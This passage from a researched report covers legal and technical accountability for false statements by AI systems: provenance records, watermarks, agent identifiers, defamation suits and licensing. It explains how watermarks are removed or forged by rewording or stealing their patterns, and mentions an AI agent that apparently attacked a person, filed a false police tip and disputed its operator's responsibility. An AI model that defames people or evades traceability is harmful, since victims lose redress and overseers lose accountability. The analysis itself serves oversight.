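More often, the record is lost, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites remove it when they process an upload. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The publication Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms that year and found that the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. Starting in January 2027, a California law passed in 2025 will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing such records.

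Makers of cameras and AI models are further along in adopting provenance records. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photograph taken with their camera app, and OpenAI attaches records to the images and videos that its models produce. But most genuine photographs still have no record, so a missing one is little reason for suspicion. Text is even harder to trace, because a sentence copied into an email or typed into a police form usually has no file that a record could be attached to.

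### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the content itself, so it can survive copying. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method for text. Before the model chooses each word, a formula based on a secret key and the previous word splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The software then makes green words somewhat more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If a passage has T words and G of them are green, the detector calculates

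z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

About half the words in text without the watermark should be green, giving a z near zero. If the detector requires a z of 4, it wrongly flags about three ordinary texts in 100,000. A 200-word passage then needs at least 129 green words to be flagged. If the model produced 140, z is 5.7 and the detector finds the watermark. If someone then rewords half the passage, the expected count falls to about 120 and z to 2.8, too low for the detector to flag it.

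Short texts are difficult even when nobody tampers with them. The Philadelphia tip was about 32 words long, so 28 of them would have had to be green. A model that chose green words 70% of the time would have produced about 22.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had an unreleased text watermark that was 99.9% effective given enough text. OpenAI acknowledged that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent less than $50 per attack learning the patterns of leading schemes, and could then remove or forge the watermarks with an average success rate above 80%. A forged watermark is worse than a missing one because it can make a developer appear responsible for a falsehood its model never produced.

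A genuine watermark usually identifies the developer of a system, not the person using it. That would still have helped Shambaugh, who could have asked the developer to check its records. But a watermark applied by software offers little protection when the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Users can then run the model with their own software. Users of the original Stable Diffusion image generator could turn off the watermark by deleting one line of code.

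Google has gone furthest in using watermarks, and said in November 2025 that its SynthID system had marked more than 20 billion items. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make AI output detectable by machines. It separately requires text to be labelled for readers, but exempts text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for. Neither kind of label shows whether a statement is true. An AI-written train timetable may be accurate, and Chase's false biography of Seigenthaler would have had no AI label because he wrote it himself.

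### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, much as each airliner has a registration number. The identifier would link to information about the system, including who deployed it, what safety certificates it had and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. An agent would present its identifier when it used a website, and the website could check with the issuer that the identifier was genuine. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find the issuer, and through the issuer, the operator.

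With such a system, the police website could have rejected the tip on July 18 or put it in a separate queue, and Shambaugh would have had someone to write to. But a valid identifier proves only that its holder vouched for the agent when it was issued, and the operator may have changed the model or its instructions since then. The identifier is also only as reliable as the issuer's check on the operator. On the blockchain registries, an owner can be just another account number, which brings back the problem of pseudonyms that are easy to replace.

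OpenAI has put a limited version into practice. Since 2025, its ChatGPT agent has signed its requests to websites, so a site can verify that a visit comes from OpenAI's service but can't tell which customer sent it. A malicious operator would not bother to sign its agent's requests. Websites could turn away agents without identifiers, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look much like a human visitor, so sites would also need some way to recognise people.

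### Proof that an account belongs to a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this without making people reveal their names. An issuer, such as a government, first checks, perhaps in person or from existing documents, that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The applicant then stores the credential on her phone. When she joins a website, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website also receives a pseudonym for her that works only there.

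If a banned user returns to the same site, she has the same pseudonym, so the ban still applies. Two sites cannot track her by comparing pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help. This is close to the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick wanted, but with much stronger privacy.

The credential does not prove that its holder wrote what her account posts. She can let an agent write it, and Adler and colleagues suggest using credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person. She can also rent the credential out. If one holder in a thousand did so in a country with 50 million credentials, buyers could open 50,000 false accounts on every site, which is still far fewer than an operator can create when accounts are free.

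Someone defamed by a pseudonymous account with a personhood credential cannot find out whom to sue, because the design deliberately prevents even the issuer from connecting the pseudonym to a name. Personhood credentials can support reputation and bans within a site, but a court needs another way to identify the speaker.

The closest thing to a large trial is World, which scans people's irises to confirm that each person registers only once. It had enrolled more than 12 million people by mid-2025. Several governments have objected to its collection of biometric data, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop.

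Making everyone use their real name would be simpler, but it has a poor record. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007. The share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% in the following year, according to the country's communications regulator. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from two popular Korean sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement. Anonymity also protects honest speakers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

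American courts generally let speakers stay anonymous until a plaintiff gives a good reason to unmask them. An agent registry could similarly keep operators' names confidential unless a court orders their release. Shambaugh called for rules that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners, with platforms obliged to enforce them. That seems the most promising approach for agents on large websites. It would do less about an agent that publishes on its operator's own server, using an open-weight model that no company can switch off.

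### Should an AI be a legal person?

All these methods look for a human or a company behind the AI. Some people have proposed that the AI itself, or a firm it runs, should answer for what it does. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Delaware officials announced a plan in July 2026 for a new legal structure, the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. The article also notes that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters well beyond the state.

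In the 2010s, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that existing American law might already allow a person to set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member, leaving the program in control of the company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal, and the Commission did not pursue it.

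The practical argument for legal personhood for AI is that it gives the victim someone to sue. A registered firm has an address for legal papers and may have assets a court can seize, so it is easier to sue than an operator who has vanished. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) makes the more ambitious suggestion that an AI able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people.

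This second argument assumes that the AI will respond to the prospect of loss. The AI sellers that Yang and colleagues studied mostly didn't respond to it unless reminded. Future agents may plan better, but this is weak support for relying on an AI's interest in its bank balance.

The main objection to legal personhood for AI is that it obscures human responsibility. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warned in *Of, for, and by the people* that people could use artificial legal persons as liability shields. Suppose someone puts a risky agent into a firm with $50,000 in assets, and the agent causes $1 million of harm. The victim recovers 5% at most, while the person who chose the agent's instructions loses only their investment. Ordinary companies create the same temptation, but they have human directors with legal duties, whom a court can question and sometimes punish. Idaho and Utah have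 passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

In the Shambaugh affair, a comment from MJ Rathbun's account disputed the claim that "the operator is responsible", partly on the ground that the operator's guidance came after the attack. Confusingly, it also presented the agent as having deployed itself. If the law treated the agent as a person, its operator could make the same argument in court, which could blur responsibility.

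Delaware could meet much of the objection by requiring an AIC to carry enough capital or insurance and by keeping a named human liable for setting it up. Personhood would then let victims sue the AIC as well as the human, but they would usually be worse off if the AIC replaced the human as defendant. An AIC can answer only for agents that someone can trace to it, and an operator who wants to stay anonymous has no reason to register an AIC.

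## Defamation law: fault, notice and correction

A victim who has found someone to sue still has to win the case. In the United States, the person suing (the plaintiff) generally has to prove five things:

- The defendant made a false statement of fact that would damage someone's reputation. "Seigenthaler was a dull editor" is an opinion and doesn't count.
- The statement was about the plaintiff.
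- The defendant published it, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person.
- The defendant was at fault.
- The statement caused harm, though many states presume harm from especially serious accusations, such as an accusation of a crime.

Chase's joke about Seigenthaler would have qualified easily.

How much fault the plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court required public officials to prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not mean spite, and the plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A reporter who copies the wrong name from a court list without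 checking it is negligent. She acts with actual malice only if she publishes the name knowing or strongly suspecting that it is wrong.

Many states reduce the damages a plaintiff can recover if the publisher promptly retracts the statement, and some rule out punitive damages unless the plaintiff first asked for a retraction. Courts can treat a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice.

Fault matters less in other countries. In England, a publisher can be liable for an honest mistake. A German court can order someone to stop repeating a false claim without finding that they were at fault.

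### Do libel suits make people more truthful?

There is little evidence that legal threats get false statements corrected, though some famous cases suggest that they do. In December 2020, the voting-technology company Smartmatic demanded retractions from Fox News and Newsmax over claims that it had helped rig the US presidential election. Within about a week, Fox broadcast an interview with an election expert who contradicted the claims, and Newsmax read out a clarification. Fox later paid $787.5 million to settle a suit by another voting company, Dominion. But unlike most victims of false statements, these companies had expensive lawyers and could point to large losses.

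Researchers have looked harder for a chilling effect, in which fear of a lawsuit stops people from publishing things that are true. Dent and Kenyon (2004), in *Defamation Law's Chilling Effect*, compared more than 1,400 newspaper articles from Australia and the United States. American law favors defendants more, and the American articles made defamatory allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate. Strict law therefore seems to suppress accusations, but the comparison can't show how many of the missing accusations were false, and the two countries' newspapers differ in other ways.

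Many libel plaintiffs care more about correcting the record than about money. Bezanson, Cranberg and Soloski (1987) interviewed American libel plaintiffs for *Libel Law and the Press* and found that most had sued mainly to restore their reputations, though most of them lost.

Fear of a lawsuit can influence a language model only through the company that runs it. An editor who fears a lawsuit drops one story, but an AI company can change a setting that affects millions of conversations. Defamation law could therefore deter many more defamatory statements than it does in a newsroom, and also discourage many more lawful ones.

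### Who is speaking?

Lawyers dispute whether Section 230, the federal law that shielded Wikipedia from liability for Chase's post, also covers AI output. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, argues that it probably does, because a model remixes other people's speech. *Can AI Libel You*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, argues the opposite. Its argument is stronger for hallucinated accusations, because no user or website supplied them. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in the Delaware motion described below, so the ruling there doesn't settle the question.

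A German court has given the fullest answer so far. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "fraud scheme". Above the search results, Google's AI Overviews feature displayed generated summaries with allegations that the publisher was known for disreputable business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and sent invoices after phone calls that never took place. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), one of the cited sources was a law firm's warning about a different company.

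On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims about the publisher and its subsidiary. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court reasoned that an overview has its own structure and wording, unlike a list of links, and that Google chose to offer the feature and alone controls its algorithms. The court also noted that the connections in the overviews between the publishers and other companies did not appear in the cited pages. German courts are lenient with search engines because people can't find their way around the web without them, but the court reasoned that people can manage without an AI summary.

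The court also worried that the publishers might have nobody to sue. They couldn't sue the cited websites over claims those websites had never made. If Google were an intermediary, liable only for obvious violations after a complaint, nobody might be liable for a subtle falsehood.

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reported that the injunction took effect immediately but is provisional, and that Google planned to appeal. In a case brought by a group of plastic surgeons, a Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview. It dismissed the case because it found that the overview in question was not false when read in full.

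The Munich court's reasoning is strongest when the AI has made something up. If an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a newspaper's website, the victim can sue the newspaper, and Google has a better claim to be an intermediary. None of the cases described here settles how to divide liability between a developer and a separate operator, because Google and OpenAI each developed and operated its own system. A user who reposts a false answer publishes it again and can be liable too.

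### How many people have to see it?

In defamation law, a statement is published once one person other than the plaintiff reads it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first American case over AI defamation to reach a judgment, OpenAI argued that a chatbot's reply to its user isn't publication. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why. It later decided the case on other grounds. The ordinary rule doesn't support OpenAI's argument, because a private letter to one person can be libellous and a chatbot's private reply is hard to distinguish from such a letter.

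Proving that anyone saw the statement is harder. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements its AI had generated, including accusations of rape and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that they are true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026. The two sides had not yet exchanged evidence, so Adams had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. Google had also assumed, for this motion alone, that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck.

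Google objected that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the statements. Starbuck mentioned his children and colleagues, and two unnamed people who had approached him, one of whom believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He also cited a figure from Google's AI, that 2,843,917 users had received the statements. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams accepted the figure for now because the system might have kept such a count and reported it correctly.

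The number is probably worthless, but Starbuck's difficulty is real. Anyone can see what a newspaper printed, and courts presume that a newspaper in circulation has readers. Someone defamed by a chatbot sees only the answers it gives her, and those don't count as publication. The company may have logs of what the chatbot told other people, but she can't demand them until her case survives a motion to dismiss. Adams' lenient approach lets plaintiffs survive that motion. But Delaware's standard for complaints is unusually low, and a federal court would have required the allegations to be plausible, not just possible.

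### Do disclaimers protect the company?

*Walters* shows how much a warning can help. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT's summary said that the suit accused Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, of embezzling the foundation's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made the accusation up.

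On May 19, 2025, the Georgia court granted summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. It gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't proved fault, and he hadn't shown any damages he could recover (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). On the first point, the court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings. OpenAI had argued in its filing that AI output is "probabilistic and not always factual", and that responsible users check it before relying on it.

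Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free speech law, had argued against this defence two years earlier in *Large Libel Models*, on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. A newspaper that calls John Smith a child molester can't escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Someone who passes on a rumour can be liable even if he says he doesn't believe it. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms of service can't waive the rights of a third person whom the chatbot defames. A label that says "this is fiction" might work, but AI companies don't want to sell their products as fiction.

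The Munich court similarly thought that people read AI summaries without opening the links to check, like the readers recognised in German media law who see only the front page. Google argues the opposite in *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says that AI Overviews described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. Mealey's (2026) reported in January that Google argued its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that the answers conveyed facts. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. He treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed question of fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Adams also declined to rule on Google's disclaimers without evidence of what users had seen.

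*Walters* is a weak precedent for disclaimers in general. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and knew the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. The court gave weight to the fact that he didn't believe the answer, but Adams noted that Delaware law doesn't require a reader to have believed it. The parties in *Walters* also had evidence about which warnings Riehl had seen.

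A writer for AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomed the ruling because it encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. The ruling may also encourage them to post a warning instead of fixing the flaw. A warning that accompanies every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong, and users who have come to trust the model may ignore it. OpenAI acknowledged the danger of such trust in a 2023 report on GPT-4, which Volokh quotes in *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*.

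### Whose state of mind counts?

Fault is the part of defamation law that fits AI worst. Chase knew that his accusation was false, but when ChatGPT generated its accusation against Walters, nobody at OpenAI had read it, so nobody there could have known or suspected that it was false.

A public figure who sues a company must prove actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication, such as the reporter and editor at a newspaper. For a new hallucination, there is usually no such person. The Georgia court found that Walters was a public figure and had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Most public figures would fail for the same reason if they sued over a chatbot's first false statement about them.

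Starbuck has tried to get around this by alleging that Google deliberately built its AI to defame people with his politics. His main evidence is the AI's own statements that it did. Adams allowed the allegation to stand because she could not rule out, before any evidence had come in, that the AI's statements about its design were informed and accurate. Volokh called such admissions "red herrings" on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). He is surely right, because a model can easily generate a confession that suits the question.

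Negligence is more promising for plaintiffs because it can concern the system's design as well as the individual sentence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court rejected this because it would make the company liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent errors, and Walters called no expert to dispute this. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that measuring care against industry practice is a problem here because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard for itself.

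A better-prepared plaintiff would name a safeguard that the company could have added at reasonable cost. A good candidate is software that searches for each quotation and removes it if no source contains it. When Volokh tested ChatGPT in March 2023, it falsely reported that a public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and cited an invented Reuters quote, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

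Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may be the plaintiff best placed to test this theory. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that, according to the complaint, former customers had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

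Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff, which would mean it had to prove only negligence, and it can point to specific losses. Volokh noted in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) that both points make its case much stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. The ruling concerned only which court should hear the case.

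### What notice changes

A victim can supply the missing state of mind by writing to the company. Until the letter arrives, nobody there knows about the false statement. Whoever reads the letter learns of the statement and, if the evidence is good, learns that it is false. If the company could stop the statement but lets its system keep producing it, the company looks much more like a newspaper that reprints a story after learning that it is wrong. Volokh thinks that continuing to publish after notice might be enough to prove actual malice.

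Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who had tried to help wrote to him that she had been unsuccessful and had resigned. His lawsuit relies more on two letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in the suit are dated after the second letter, the first five only two days after it.

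Adams thought that these letters might show actual malice, but they aren't in the court record, so Starbuck must still prove that they identified the same false statements. He must also prove that the letters reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but didn't. Google argued that lawyers don't control the model. Adams was not convinced, since managing such a system is a team effort and the team might include the legal department.

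Notice also mattered in Munich. Google asked the court to hold it responsible only if it had ignored a complaint, and the court said it had ignored one. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information about the complaint.

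The courts in these cases have yet to decide how closely the later falsehood must match the one in the letter. Keene says he complained in May and June 2025 about the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". According to his amended complaint of October 14, 2026, an overview repeated the claim in June 2026. If he can prove that, it is good evidence that Google knew of the problem and failed to fix it. But the amended complaint also covers overviews that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and Google would not learn from a letter about an invented murder sentence that those descriptions are false.

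Starbuck has the same difficulty with his first complaint, which concerned a false link to a white supremacist. Courts could decide that repeated warnings about one person require a company to check everything its AI generates about him. That would help people like Starbuck, but it would come close to making the company liable for every error. The safer rule would limit notice to the claim the victim identified and rewordings of it.

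### Correcting an answer that doesn't exist yet

A newspaper can correct a false article on its website by editing one page. A chatbot composes each answer when a user asks, so there is no single page to correct, and a false accusation may disappear for a week and then return in different words.

The quickest remedy is a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The crudest filters block a name. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name or a few others, including "David Mayer", a name OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Such a filter stops the false accusation, but it also blocks true information about the person and about anyone who shares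 the name.

A more precise filter uses another model to check whether an answer makes a particular accusation, but it will miss some. If 100,000 people ask about someone and 2% of the answers contain the accusation, a filter that catches 95% of those 2,000 answers still lets 100 through.

The company can also improve retrieval, the step in which software finds documents for the model. When someone asks about Hood, for example, the model could receive an accurate account of the scandal before it answers. This helps if good documents exist and the model follows them. The Munich overviews cited web pages and still got the facts wrong. Retrieval can also find documents about the wrong person. In a 2023 lawsuit, the aerospace expert Jeffery Battle alleged that Microsoft's Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. A federal judge sent the case to private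 arbitration in 2024.

Retraining is the most thorough correction because it changes the model itself, but it is slow and expensive. A hallucinated accusation may also appear nowhere in the training data, leaving nothing to delete. Researchers have developed ways to edit single facts in a model without retraining it. Cohen and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that such edits often don't update related facts. For example, a model edited to say that a man has no criminal record might still name the prison where he supposedly served his sentence.

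Filters are therefore the best first response. The company can then improve retrieval, and change the model when it next trains one. Retraction has to work differently for AI, because no single correction guarantees that the next answer will be right. A court could require the company to ask its model about the victim many times, in different words, and report how often it repeats the accusation. AI companies that have kept their logs also have an advantage over newspapers, because they can find the users who received the false answer and send them a correction.

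### The right to accurate personal data

European data-protection law offers another way to demand a correction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and it lets people have errors about themselves corrected or erased. They don't have to prove negligence or damage to their reputation, so even a wrong date of birth can be a violation.

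In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in a way that would also hide other information about the person.

In March 2025, noyb filed a more serious complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had told him that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons. The answer also included accurate details, such as his home town and the number of his children. ChatGPT could by then search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

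That argument raises the unsettled question of whether a model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store it, although their answers may include it. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board said this has to be decided model by model. For someone in Holmen's position, a model's answers matter more than what it stores, and on either view an answer about a named person can be personal data.

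Edwards and Binns (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, compare libel law with data protection law and conclude that data protection may offer more meaningful help. Libel law varies between countries and focuses on compensating past harm rather than preventing further false answers. They concede that researchers are still working out whether companies can technically comply with a demand to correct or erase data. The GDPR also protects only living people, so the Munich publishers couldn't have used it to correct claims about their companies.

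### The case for liability, and the objections

Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023) makes the most thorough case for applying ordinary defamation law to AI companies. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he argues that AI output deserves as much constitutional protection as the New York Times, but the newspaper can be liable for libel, so an AI company can be too. The Munich court also found liability, although it held, as Security Management reported, that AI statements have no free-speech rights because an algorithm produces them.

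Volokh considers the objection that liability could be expensive, especially if judges and juries without technical training have to decide which safeguards were feasible. But courts already make similar decisions about cars, medicines and surgery. There have also been few suits so far, though a large award could quickly change that. By July 2026, Volokh had counted nine in the United States on Reason's *Large Libel Models* page, and two of those alleged that an AI had mischaracterised real events rather than invented them. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's statement, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Meta had settled an earlier suit by Starbuck and hired him as an adviser.

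In *The First Stab Theory*, he discusses another objection, which he calls perhaps the strongest. Liability might deprive people of AI answers, which can be useful as a first attempt at research that the user then checks. Riehl used an AI answer this way, but an employer with 50 applications might read that one applicant has a conviction and move on to the next without checking. If Wolf River's account is accurate, its customers didn't treat the overview as a first attempt either.

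Over-blocking is harder to answer. A company that risks a lawsuit whenever it ignores a complaint may delete whatever people complain about, true or false. PPC Land reports that German businesses have systematically used the EU's rules for online platforms to remove critical reviews. Keene, for example, became known because he went to prison on drug charges and, while there, helped the FBI by befriending a suspected killer. A filter that blocked every mention of Keene and crime would block the true story along with the false one.

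A fault requirement reduces this danger because a company that receives a complaint can check the court records and leave the accusation up if it is true. Hallucinations are also easier to check than a stranger's account of a bad meal, since the cited article either exists and contains the claim or doesn't. But checking still takes more work than deleting, and the company loses almost nothing when one true fact disappears from its answers. Courts and legislators could restore some balance by requiring complainants to identify the exact claim and supply evidence that it is false, and by penalising complaints made in bad faith.

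The James Madison Institute worries more broadly that liability rules could act as a prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone hears it. That would be a fair criticism of the rule Walters wanted, under which a company could be liable however careful it was. The criticism is weaker against liability that begins when the company ignores good evidence about a particular statement.

### Falsehoods that defame nobody

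Defamation law doesn't cover many false statements because they don't damage the reputation of anyone who can sue. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may kill someone, but the error isn't defamatory. The invented refund rule costs customers money, but it isn't an accusation. American law doesn't let relatives sue over lies about the dead, and members of large groups usually can't sue over a lie about the whole group. A false claim that makes someone look better than he is isn't defamation either.

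Other laws cover some of these cases, such as consumer protection law for the refund rule. A general duty of truthfulness would have to cover the rest, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which accused no identifiable person.

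## Professional licensing and the human signature

Another way to prevent a wrong dose of medicine is to restrict who may prescribe it. Professional licensing reserves certain work, such as writing prescriptions or representing clients in court, for people whom a public authority has approved. Unlike a libel suit, which begins after the damage, licensing is meant to prevent damage by keeping incompetent people out of the work.

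An American doctor passes national examinations, then works under senior doctors for at least a year, and usually for three or more. Her licence lets her practise medicine in one state, while a nurse's or pharmacist's licence covers a narrower range of work. If she proves dangerous, the state medical board can suspend or revoke her licence. A patient can also sue her for malpractice, but must prove that she fell short of what a competent doctor would have done and that this caused the injury. Insurance pays most such claims, so a patient can collect even if the doctor has little money.

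### Does licensing raise quality?

The best evidence that licensing works comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began requiring midwives to hold licences, at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences in timing to estimate that licensing cut maternal deaths by around 7%.

Most other studies are less encouraging. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, examined the teeth of 464 new Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with strict dental licensing had no healthier teeth than the others, though dentists in those states charged more. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where people hire painters, electricians and other tradespeople. Customers considered prices and reviews but paid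 hardly any attention to whether the site had verified a licence. Stricter state rules were associated with higher prices, but not with better reviews or more returning customers. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), counted twelve studies of how licensing affects quality, two of which found that stricter licensing improved it.

These studies mostly compare strict licensing with less strict licensing, so they can't show what would happen with no licensing at all. The midwife study comes closer to answering that question, and it covers a period when many midwives had no formal training and patients had no good way to tell which ones did.

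*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compares doctors with nurse practitioners, who have less training, in 44 emergency departments for American veterans. Chance largely determined which of the two a patient saw. The nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse on average, but in 38% of randomly chosen pairs the nurse practitioner outperformed the doctor. The type of licence someone holds is therefore a poor guide to how well that person performs, even though it gives some indication of how holders perform on average.

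Licensing seems most useful where many providers are bad and customers can't judge them. Customers clearly can't judge medical chatbots. Whether many providers are bad depends on the product, and finding out requires a good test.

### What an exam score predicts

An examination covers a small part of a doctor's work, but it is informative because human skills tend to go together. A student who can diagnose a written case has usually also learned to question a patient. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) compared the examination scores of 2,525 foreign-trained doctors with their hospital patients' outcomes. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that an extra 20 points on one of the licensing examinations was associated with a death rate about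 4% lower.

Language models have passed medical examinations since 2023, but their skills don't go together the way a person's do. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain were given short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the three models tested named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, and did no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. Users left out symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask users better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

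Even within an examination, small changes to the questions can lower a model's score. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. Doctors might have found the altered questions harder too, but the researchers didn't test any.

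A licensing examination for AI would therefore have to include conversations with real patients and many versions of each problem, since Kelly and colleagues found that a model can fail one version and solve nearly identical ones every time. A test of 10,000 cases would be impractical for a medical student, but a model can finish it overnight and take it again after every update.

### One flaw in every copy

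Medical boards protect patients mainly by retraining or removing a small number of bad doctors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims over ten years. A board that acts on those doctors prevents a lot of harm and leaves the other 99% at work.

Copies of an AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so a medical board can't protect patients by suspending the most dangerous 1%. If one copy overlooks a bad combination of two drugs, the others probably will too, and suspending the model takes the service away from every patient at once. But one update can also fix every copy, while no board can retrain a whole profession in a few days. Aviation is a better precedent than medical discipline. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators grounded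 every plane of that type in March 2019 and didn't let it fly passengers again until Boeing had changed the software.

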